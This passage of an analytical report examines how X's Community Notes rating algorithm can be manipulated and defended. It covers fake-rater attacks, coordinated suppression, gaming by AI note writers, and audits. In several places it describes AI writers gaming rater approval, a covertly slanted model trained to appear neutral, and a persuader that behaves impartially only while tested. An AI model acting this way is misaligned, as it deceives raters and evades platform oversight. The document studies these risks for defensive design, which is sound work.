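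Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, examined blocking across a whole system. Real data don't show which raters are dishonest, so they used simulated data. They gave each of 20,000 notes a true helpfulness and a political leaning, and each of 10,750 raters a leniency and a leaning. The simulated raters produced about 1.84 million ratings, distributed among notes and raters much as they are on X. Truong and colleagues then ran X's open-source algorithm on these ratings and compared the results with the notes' true helpfulness.

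The algorithm made few errors when every rater rated every note. In a test with 2,000 raters and 2,000 notes, it left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished, and 7.0% of the notes it published were unhelpful. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, both error rates rose to roughly 30–40%, even though all the raters were honest and neither raters nor notes were polarized.

Truong and colleagues then added bad raters, who rated ordinary notes honestly but reversed their ratings of notes good enough to publish. When they reversed all of those ratings, the system published only unhelpful notes once bad raters made up about 12% of all raters. When they reversed only about 70% of them, it took more than 20% of raters to produce the same result.

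The collapse is sudden because the filter removes raters who often disagree with the algorithm's verdicts, and those verdicts depend on the ratings. With few bad raters, the verdicts are mostly right and the filter removes nearly all the bad raters. Once there are enough of them to change the verdicts, they begin to look reliable and the filter stops removing them. X's documentation on Community Notes presents this filter as a protection against manipulation, but the simulation suggests that it fails when the manipulation is large enough to change the verdicts.

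In the other version, the bad raters attacked only helpful notes that leaned a particular way. When they made up about 20% of raters, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes they targeted. The publication rate for notes with that leaning fell from around 20% to around 1%, while notes with the opposite leaning were hardly affected. The attack was easier when honest raters were more polarized, and when raters mainly rated notes from one side, whether their own or the other. Depending on these conditions, bad raters had to make up between 5% and 19% of all raters to suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

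The raters that Truong and colleagues call coordinated only have to share a target. They don't need to communicate, use false accounts or pretend to hold a viewpoint. Twenty percent of the people in the study's X dataset would be about 230,000, far more than most campaigns could recruit. But a much smaller group could make up 20% of the raters on an obscure topic. The simulation did not test this, and the result might differ because the rest of the system would still be working normally.

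The simulated attackers also had an unrealistic advantage because they could tell exactly which notes were good enough to publish, whereas real attackers would make mistakes. Truong and colleagues also counted a note as published if it met the basic limits on score and factor, so their figures don't measure the protection from X's additional checks.

### Two sets of figures that measure different things

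The two studies address different questions, so their results can't be combined to conclude that either ten ratings or a fifth of all raters is enough to defeat bridging. Selvam and colleagues asked how much help one existing note would need to get onto the platform, and their 10.7% is a share of notes. The 20% in Truong and colleagues' study is a share of raters, because they asked how many hostile raters it would take to keep a whole class of good notes off the platform.

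The attackers also behave differently in the two studies. In the first, they imitate opposing viewpoints and approve the same note. In the second, they are a random sample of raters with ordinary viewpoints who vote down good notes. These bad raters barely increased the share of unhelpful notes that got published, but none of them was trying to promote anything, so the result does not show that the algorithm resists false promotion.

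Both studies point to the same weakness. The algorithm evaluates notes based on who rated them, and it evaluates those raters based on their ratings, so someone who manipulates enough ratings also distorts the standard used to detect manipulation.

### Attempts to suppress notes on X

There is some evidence that people try to get notes removed from X, but it is hard to show that they succeed. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a Telegram channel, Shadow of Ezra, with more than 160,000 subscribers. An X account of the same name had claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy used "vitamin B" as code for methamphetamine. A note disputing the claim reached helpful status within about three hours, and the channel then asked its subscribers to rate the note as not helpful. About a day later, the note lost its status.

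CJR found at least twenty other appeals of this kind from Shadow of Ezra and a second channel. The timing is suggestive, but many displayed notes lose their status anyway, and we don't know how many subscribers were eligible to rate notes or how many did. This case is also unusually visible because the appeal was public.

Ordinary partisanship can have the same effect without an organizer. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, an automated news feed added one group of candidates' totals a minute before it added those of Spencer Pratt, the conservative candidate. Posts on X claimed that Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in the first update, though he had received 21,870 votes in the two updates together, more than either of his main rivals. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026) reports that people and AI systems wrote more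 than 50 notes correcting the claim, and that X displayed none of them.

The notes had plenty of ratings, and the article attributes their failure to voting along party lines. If so, good writing was not enough to win approval from readers who wanted the claim to be true. A platform would also find it very hard to distinguish partisan voting from an organized attack, because sincere partisans and paid ones leave similar ratings. Discarding the ratings of every group that votes alike would remove much of the disagreement that bridging relies on.

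### Comparing all ratings with the ones X asked for

X's most direct defence against synthetic consensus relies on attackers having to choose which note to rate, while many ordinary raters respond to a request from X. X sends contributors notifications and shows them a feed of notes that need ratings. *Needs Your Help ranking*, a page of X's Community Notes documentation, says the feed is designed to make it more likely that people with diverse perspectives rate each note.

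X now scores a note a second time using only the ratings it solicited. If this score differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X does not show the note. Selvam and colleagues developed this check, which they call population sample filtering, and X deployed it before they published the attack.

Suppose 20 people have rated a note and 60% on each side approve. Twenty false helpful ratings, split between the sides, would raise overall approval to 80%, enough for the note to pass. But suppose X had solicited ten of the honest ratings, and 60% of those were also favorable. The note's simplified score would then be 0.40 with all the ratings and 0.20 with only the solicited ones, so X could block it.

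False accounts may receive rating requests too, but the attacker doesn't control which accounts are asked. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if X asked a random 1% of raters, an attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts to have the same influence. This estimate comes from a simple cost model and depends heavily on random selection, so the protection weakens if fewer of the requests are sent at random.

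The check also has to allow for chance. Suppose 80% of all raters honestly approve a note, and X blocks it if no more than 60% of the solicited ratings are favourable. With ten solicited ratings, chance alone would block about 12% of such notes, compared with about 0.3% with forty. But the typical AI note in Li and Bakker's field study received only 22 ratings in total, so X would have to wait much longer to collect forty solicited ones, if it ever could. X could instead tolerate a larger difference between the two scores, but it would then miss more manipulation. The check is least useful for notes that were already close to passing, because they need only a few false ratings to pass, and those change their scores very little.

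It also works in only one direction. As Selvam and colleagues describe it, a large discrepancy prevents a note from being displayed, but does not get a note displayed if hostile raters have pushed its score down. Nor does it catch a slanted note that both camps honestly like, because the solicited ratings will confirm the note's high score.

### Other safeguards

X also looks for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously similar. In a 2025 announcement quoted in BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025), X said it had extended this search to coordination between note writers and raters. Flagged ratings no longer help a note reach helpful status. According to Selvam and colleagues, X may also drop such ratings entirely, or recalculate the scores without them and look for notes whose scores change a lot. They consider this detection the existing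 safeguard best suited to countering synthetic consensus, because the more notes a group of accounts supports together, the clearer the pattern becomes.

Three simpler rules supplement the search:

- X recalculates each score without the most active 0.1% of raters. A note that scores too low in this test has to gather more ratings.
- A note needs at least four helpful ratings from each side of the main line of disagreement. This stops one-sided campaigns, but false accounts that imitate both sides would meet the requirement.
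- If a note attracts many tags for problems such as missing or unreliable sources, X raises its display threshold from 0.40 to 0.50.

The last rule gives careful raters some extra influence. In the earlier example of an invented statistic, raters who noticed the problem could be given more weight if they also tagged it.

### The cost in speed and openness

Stronger defences are possible, but most would make Community Notes slower or less open. X could require more ratings or a higher score, which would delay notes further. It could demand stricter proof of identity, but this would exclude some honest contributors. Tests to keep out automated accounts would put off some occasional raters. Letting only a random selection of contributors rate each note would be a strong defence, but notes would receive fewer ratings. X avoids this by letting everyone rate and using the solicited ratings as a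 check.

Adding more dimensions of disagreement to the model might help, since false accounts would have to imitate more viewpoints. But Selvam and colleagues warn that the model might then start bridging differences in taste, such as whether people like jokes in notes, and give less weight to political differences.

The hardest choice is how much data and code X should publish. Both help attackers estimate how the algorithm models each account and note, so publishing less would make attacks harder. But Selvam and colleagues used the same data to find the weakness, and Truong and colleagues used it to make their simulation realistic. X said in its 2025 announcement that its detection of coordinated raters uses only public data and that the effects are public, so outsiders can check whom it excludes. A secret system might catch more manipulation, but users would have to trust X not to misuse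 it.

Meta faces a similar decision about where to use community notes. Its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content policies, points out that the system relies on a diverse and independent group of contributors acting in good faith. The board doubts that this holds in countries where organized networks have repeatedly used large numbers of accounts to spread deception, and expects AI to make such networks easier to run. It recommends that Meta leave those countries out until data show that its safeguards are adequate.

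The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match* reports that the board is also concerned about AI contributors. The board warns that someone could train a model to subtly favour certain narratives or exploit the rating system while appearing neutral.

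## Do the ratings stay informative once many writers aim at them?

Ratings are informative if they separate better notes from worse ones. False ratings can prevent this, but even honest ratings can become less informative because writers learn what raters reward. Strategic classification, a branch of machine learning, studies scoring systems in which people can change the features that determine their score.

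In *Strategic ranking*, Liu, Garg and Borgs (2022) describe a university that notices a link between extracurricular activities and later success, and starts to admit applicants on that basis. Applicants then list more activities without spending any time on them. This is gaming, because the score rises but quality does not. If applicants raised their test scores by learning more, both score and quality would rise, which is improvement. The usual remedy for gaming is to put more weight on features that are hard to fake.

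Suppose an hour of checking sources raises a note's approval by two percentage points, and an hour of polishing its tone raises it by three. A writer who wants only approval will polish the tone. If showing raters the sources beside the note increased the gain from checking to four points, the same writer would check sources instead. The platform can therefore change what writers do without identifying those who only want approval, as long as an hour of honest work raises approval more than an hour of polishing.

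A language model lets writers produce smooth, neutral prose with almost no effort. This could help, because once every note has a good tone, writers can gain an advantage only through their facts, their sources and which posts they choose. But competition will improve those only as far as raters can tell good from bad.

### What the score rewards

Most features of Community Notes reward some improvement and some gaming.

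| Feature | Improvement it rewards | Gaming it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Approval from both sides | removing insults and partisan claims | omitting important facts that one side resents |
| Raters who value sources | citing a source that supports the claim | citing a respected outlet that does not |
| Higher threshold after complaints about sources | replacing weak sources | making claims that few raters will check |
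| Penalty on notes with few ratings | writing where many people will benefit | ignoring harmful posts with small audiences |
| Quotas based on the hit rate | holding back weak notes | holding back good notes on divisive subjects |

A writer can also improve its notes without getting more of them published. Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* describes an AI system that writes notes correcting rumours about American elections. Several models select posts, draft notes and check one another's work, and a person approves each note before submission. The project's creator found that accuracy and neutral wording did not guarantee that raters would publish a note. Such a writer can keep covering elections and fail often, or move to easier subjects and get a larger share of its notes published.

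### Two models of writers who respond to rankings

Liu and colleagues model applicants who compete for a fixed number of places. Each applicant's score is a skill component multiplied by an effort component. Each extra bit of effort is harder than the last, and effort is equally hard for everyone. In equilibrium, where no applicant could do better by changing only their own effort, applicants' chances of admission are the same as if nobody had made any effort.

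For instance, if a platform has room for ten notes and each of a hundred writers doubles their note's score, the platform still picks the same ten. Readers benefit if the writers raised their scores by checking facts, but not if they did it by polishing the wording.

The result depends on writers finding it equally hard to raise their scores. If an honest writer raises a score from 85 to 170, while a persuader with a simulated jury raises one from 60 to 180, the weaker note ranks higher. Liu and colleagues also find that competition widens the gap between groups with unequal resources unless the designer chooses the rewards carefully.

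Community Notes only partly fits this model. A note has to pass a fixed threshold, so in principle every good note could pass. But notes compete for a limited supply of ratings.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2023) models a platform that learns which producers to recommend from users' past reactions. Producers earn a fixed reward each time the platform recommends them, and better content costs them more to make. They care more about the near future than the distant one. The platform has to choose a producer before seeing the new content. For simplicity, the model assumes that producers plan all their content at the start.

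Under standard learning algorithms, producers' effort in this model falls towards zero because the platform adjusts its recommendations less and less over time, so one good item adds little to a producer's future rewards. With one plausible set of numbers (quadratic costs, and rewards that lose a tenth of their value at each step), the upper limit on quality falls from about 0.9 at step 100 to 0.09 at step 10,000. Hu and colleagues show that other algorithms can keep effort up by punishing producers of low-quality content.

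Community Notes avoids part of this problem, because raters judge each note before the public sees it and a writer cannot rely on an old reputation. The quota for AI writers also resembles the proposed punishment, because it uses results from the past 14 days and recent failures count no matter how long the writer has been active. But the quota punishes low approval, so it gives writers a reason to keep working without giving them a reason to improve their notes rather than game the score.

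### More notes than raters can check

According to figures in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, submissions grew by more than half between late 2025 and early 2026, but the number of ratings rose by only about 3%.

Many notes therefore get too few ratings to be tested properly. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of undecided notes have fewer than ten ratings, and ten is effectively the minimum for helpful status. The shortage probably affects difficult subjects most. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* cites a 2026 paper by Wack, Warren and Alam, who found that raters are less likely to rate notes on claims that take more effort to research and refute.

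X's Community Writer predicts which notes will succeed, with the aim of saving raters' time. In June 2026, 29% of ratings on its notes went to notes that reached helpful status, compared with 17% for notes by top human writers. That makes rating more rewarding, and Miller and colleagues hope it will keep volunteers involved. It also means that a model of raters' past preferences increasingly determines which notes they can rate. If past raters overlooked some kind of error, the model would not have learned to filter it out.

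Early deletion has a similar drawback. A program that deleted every note with at least two unhelpful ratings among its first three would delete about 10% of the notes that 80% of raters would eventually approve. The Community Writer's rule is more careful, since it also uses raters' viewpoints and tags, and acts on three or four ratings only when its confidence is very high. But any such rule lets a few early raters decide for everyone else.

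Raters still don't approve notes automatically. Even after all this filtering, the Community Writer earned a helpful rating on only 7.9% to 10.5% of the posts for which it submitted a note, depending on the stream. Some of the failures were due more to a lack of ratings than to dislike. Still, if X's own team predicts success this imperfectly, an outside persuader's simulated raters would presumably make many mistakes too.

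### Drafts that sound alike

Competition may also push AI notes towards the bland style that Li and colleagues expect from models trained on the score. Eilat and Rosenfeld (2023) show in *Performative Recommendation* how this can happen even without copying. In their model, creators know how the platform scores content and edit their items to score higher, but face a penalty that grows with the size of the edit. The model represents each item and each user's taste as arrows of the same length, and the score is highest when the two point the same way. Creators therefore turn their items towards the average taste of their potential audience.

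Suppose editing takes enough effort that each round only halves the angle between an item and that average. Two items that start 60 degrees from it on opposite sides are 120 degrees apart. They are 60 degrees apart after one round and 15 degrees apart after three.

Bridging probably puts more pressure on writers to converge than an ordinary feed does, because they all need approval from the same pool of raters. In an ordinary feed, creators with different audiences may have reason to write differently, which preserves some variety. However, notes are about different posts that each call for different facts, an important counterweight that the model leaves out.

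As writers converge on similar notes, ratings become less useful because chance differences begin to outweigh real ones. Suppose that raters approve 80% of the time on average, and that a note's true approval rate typically differs from this average by 10 percentage points. With 16 ratings per note, chance also shifts the observed approval rate by about 10 points, so half of the variance in observed rates reflects real differences. If writers converge until notes differ by only 2.5 points, that share falls to about 6%. The platform would then need 256 ratings per note to bring it back to half.

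Notes with the same tone and the same approval can still differ in accuracy or in which facts they leave out. This similarity would be harmless only if the notes had also become equally good.

No published study seems to have compared the spread of scores before and after X admitted AI writers. In the field study in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, more of the AI notes than the human notes stayed undecided, as one would expect if AI notes' scores cluster in the middle. But the AI notes also had fewer ratings, and they came from a single system.

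Eilat and Rosenfeld propose training the platform's ranking model with a penalty for similar content that takes into account how creators will respond. The penalty increased variety in simulations and in an experiment that combined real restaurant data with simulated creators, but none of these tests included anyone trying to persuade. Li and colleagues suggest a simpler step for notes, grouping near-identical drafts and showing raters a small, varied selection. This would also require fewer ratings, but it would give the selection software more influence over what raters see. A persuader could respond with drafts that differ in wording but share the same slant.

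### Fewer human writers

The share of new human writers who kept writing was falling before AI writers could have had much effect. Among people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*. The share fell to 34% for those who started in the first half of 2024 and 31% for those who started in the second half. X admitted AI writers in September 2025, so only the last group's follow-up period overlaps with their arrival.

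The total community is still growing, though apparently more slowly. About 350,000 people wrote or rated a note for the first time in 2025, and another 128,000 did so between December 2025 and June 2026. The number of people who write at least one note a month settled at about 40,000 in the second half of 2024. About 605,000 people write or rate notes in a month.

Li and colleagues worry that people will lose motivation if AI dominates the platform. This could happen if AI notes displace human notes and newcomers give up because nobody sees their work. The study of retention tested part of this by comparing first-time writers whose notes scored just above 0.40 with those whose notes scored just below. It estimated that publication raised the chance of writing another note by 9.6 percentage points, but the uncertainty ranged from a 3-point decrease to a 24-point increase. Mohammadi and colleagues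 cite an earlier version of the study for a 5% increase in retention, which now looks too definite.

People also contribute for other reasons. When a fault briefly hid all notes in May 2025, the number of contributors was still 57% of its usual level. AI may instead draw people away by answering their questions directly. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* cites Zhou and Hou's finding that engagement with Community Notes fell after X introduced Grok.

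Losing a few writers could matter a great deal, because the most prolific 1% of authors have written 36% of all helpful notes since the start of 2024, though some of them may be AI accounts. Human writers supply local knowledge and objections that a model may miss, and competing notes give raters something to compare. When a post has a helpful AI note and no human has proposed one, Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people saw the AI note and were satisfied with it. But some people may never have seen the post, or may have stopped trying to compete.

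Fewer writers could eventually mean fewer raters. New contributors have to rate notes before they can write any, so some people presumably rate to earn that right. If writing loses its appeal, those people may never start rating. There is no direct evidence of this yet, and the total number of ratings has stayed roughly constant, which suggests that any loss has been small so far.

### Helping raters and changing who rates

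Li and colleagues suggest giving raters two AI assistants. One would argue against a note by checking its sources and looking for contrary evidence, and the other would defend it. The rater would then judge the dispute without doing all the research. This idea comes from AI safety, where researchers hope that arguments between AI systems will help people supervise systems with more knowledge than they have.

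Such critiques address errors that raters could recognize but don't have time to find. In the earlier example, a note with an invented statistic failed if 12% of its would-be supporters noticed the error, so a critique that persuaded one supporter in eight would be enough to make it fail. A critique could also point out a missing fact, such as the awkward figure on page 300 of the budget report.

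Li and colleagues present this as a research idea but do not test it. They acknowledge that the assistants could make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the note. Raters might also simply follow the more persuasive assistant. If most of them did, X would be counting one AI's opinion many times, and a persuader would need to convince only that AI. A trial could measure this by giving raters some correct critiques and some false ones.

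Bridging within topics addresses a different failure. The core model gives each rater one position, even though someone may side with conservatives on tax and liberals on immigration. A note praising the immigration bill could therefore win approval from left and right while appealing only to people who already favour immigration. A model fitted only to immigration ratings would place these people on the same side. In the simplified example of eighteen raters who trusted the same institutions, this kind of change cut the score from about 0.6 to 0.27.

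The evidence for using a separate model for each topic is indirect. Andreou and Sirivianos found that a second dimension improved predictions across the whole platform, which suggests that one position per rater loses useful information. But each topic's model would have much less data. Someone with 40 ratings spread evenly over eight topics would have only five in each, and the 2022 version of Community Notes ignored raters with fewer than ten. Attackers would need fewer accounts to distort a small topic, and X would have to decide where one topic ends and another begins.

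Asking new raters to judge a note again after it has passed would mainly catch notes that passed by luck. It would also help if a writer had timed the note to reach a favourable early audience, or if important facts emerged later. This already happens informally to some extent, because displayed notes attract more ratings and a substantial share of them lose their status. But these new raters volunteer, and may do so because they object to the note, so a random sample of raters would give a fairer test.

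The extra ratings would add a modest amount of work. If 10% of notes pass and each of those gets 40 more ratings, the average is four extra ratings per proposed note. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* examined a period in which human notes averaged about 76 raters and AI notes about 33, so four more would add roughly 5–12%. But new raters will approve a well-made slanted note for the same reasons as the original raters.

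### Accuracy audits

Expert audits that are separate from the ratings can help detect helpfulness hacking, because experts can check claims that ordinary raters accept. In the best-known audit, a 2024 study, medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes related to COVID-19 to be accurate. Miller and colleagues cite this result as evidence for the system, but the study predates AI writers, so it cannot show whether notes stay accurate when a model selects them to win raters' approval.

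An audit's result also depends on what it checks. Wu and colleagues checked the use of sources, and only about three quarters of the health notes rated helpful passed. A useful audit would report both the helpfulness ratings and the results of the source check.

Auditors would have to check many notes to detect a small decline in accuracy. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in inaccurate notes from 3% to 6%, they would need about 750 notes from each period. The Community Writer had helpful notes on roughly 3,600 posts in June 2026, so each sample would be about a fifth of a month's output. That is expensive but possible for a large company.

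Random audits could also change writers' incentives. Suppose X audited 5% of displayed notes and, for each inaccurate one it found, took away as much quota as 30 successful notes would earn. Each inaccurate displayed note would then lose its writer an expected 1.5 notes' worth of quota, more than the one note's worth it earned. Writers would have a reason to check claims that raters never question.

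Audits have a political drawback, because somebody has to appoint the auditors, and part of the appeal of Community Notes was that it did not depend on experts whom one side distrusts. X could reduce the problem by choosing auditors from both camps and publishing their reasons, but this would slow the audits. Audits would also fail to catch a persuader who uses only true claims.

### Limits and labels for AI writers

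X tests an AI writer's 50 most recent submissions before its notes can go to raters. At least 95% must have working links, and a classifier must rate at least 98% as free of harassment and abuse. Another model predicts whether raters will think each note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. These tests stop careless writers, but a capable persuader should pass all of them.

They have also turned away very few accounts. Of the 65 that began the process, 5 failed the test for relevance and opinion, 13 never submitted enough notes to finish, and 15 passed but never published anything. The other 32 submitted notes to raters, and 19 of those were still active in June 2026.

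Quotas help protect raters from overload, but they don't stop a writer that is good at winning approval. An AI writer needs a hit rate of at least 5% to see more than the smallest stream of posts. The hit rate is the percentage of a writer's notes that reach helpful status minus the percentage that are rejected. Human writers average only about 1.4%, with 10.4% of their notes reaching helpful status and 9.0% rejected. The calculation leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so writers lose less by covering posts with small audiences. However, one organization can run several AI writers under different accounts.

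X marks AI notes with purple text where contributors rate them. The label lets raters be more sceptical and researchers compare AI notes with human ones. But it doesn't show what the writer wants, and a persuader can avoid it by having a person submit the text. The label may also lead raters who distrust AI to reject good notes. The better ratings for AI notes in the field study suggest that this effect is not overwhelming, but they don't show how the same notes would have been rated without a label.

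### Reviewing an author's whole output

All these defences evaluate notes one at a time or evaluate a writer by approval and accuracy. To detect steering, a reviewer would have to check whether a writer's notes, taken together, favour one side more than an honest selection would.

Some of what is needed to measure the combined slant of a writer's notes already exists. X keeps a record of each writer's successes and failures, and its public data give every note an author ID, so outsiders can collect an anonymous author's notes. The code for the Community Writer lists its accounts, so outsiders can study all of its output. Journalists have at least looked for political campaigns, as in Indicator's investigation *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes*, which is linked from its *AI Community Notes tracker*. But the entry tests and quotas that Miller and colleagues describe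 do not measure the combined slant of a writer's notes, and it is unclear whether any platform has used such a measure to restrict a writer.

The main difficulty is choosing the baseline. Suppose an author writes 60 notes about an immigration bill, 45 correcting its critics and 15 correcting its supporters. If both sides make equally many false claims, an impartial author would correct critics about 30 times, and chance would typically shift that number by about 4. A total of 45 would then be very suspicious. If critics make twice as many false claims as supporters, the expected number is 40, and 45 is unremarkable.

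AI writers are easier to review than people because X supplies the stream of posts they choose from. A reviewer could compare the posts each AI writer covered with the misleading ones it skipped, using the same stream for every AI writer. People can write about any post they see, so there is no such stream to check their choices against. Reviewers would still have to decide which posts in the stream were misleading.

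X could also test an AI writer before admitting it, using pairs of false posts that differ only in direction, such as one claiming the bill will double waiting times and another claiming it will halve them. If the writer regularly corrected one side's posts and ignored the other's, X could detect the slant without counting real errors. A persuader that recognized the test could behave impartially until it was over, so X would need to mix the pairs into ordinary work.

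Reviewing each account separately is less effective when a writer splits notes across several accounts. If the author of the 60 notes used six accounts with ten notes each, a typical account would correct critics seven or eight times out of ten. An impartial author facing equal numbers of errors from each side would have about a 17% chance of correcting critics at least seven times out of ten. Reviewers would have to link the accounts first, perhaps by their timing or sources.

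A review could also harm honest specialists. Someone who knows immigration law may notice mostly one kind of error, and an automatic penalty would push that person to write unnecessary notes for balance. X could more safely treat an unusual record as a reason to look more closely, or invite notes from writers with different interests. That would restore some of the missing facts without X having to prove anyone's intentions.

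### How much to publish

Researchers can use the public code and data to find faults, but writers can also use them to train models that predict which notes will succeed. X has released the training code for the Community Writer's models, which are used to choose promising posts and delete failing notes. A persuader could adapt much of this work.

Keeping the scoring rule and data secret would slow such a writer but not stop it. A successful AI writer can submit up to 500 notes a day and see which ones pass, so it could learn much about a hidden scoring rule by experimenting. Closing the data would hurt researchers more, because they have no comparable way to run experiments.

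X could instead make display partly random, so that the result of optimizing a note is less certain. Under a fixed threshold, raising a new note's score from 0.39 to 0.41 can take it from no chance of being displayed to certain display. If the chance rose steadily from zero at 0.30 to 100% at 0.50, the same gain would add only 10 percentage points. Liu and colleagues find that this kind of randomness reduces the pressure on applicants but gives a worse result for the institution that wants the best ones. On Community Notes, some weaker notes would appear while some better ones would not.

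The timing of data releases is easier to change. The most successful AI writers see ratings two days before researchers do, so those with the most reason to optimize against the ratings get them first. Delaying the ratings for writers too would slow their experiments, but the Community Writer uses early ratings to withdraw weak notes, so raters would spend more time on notes that were going to fail.
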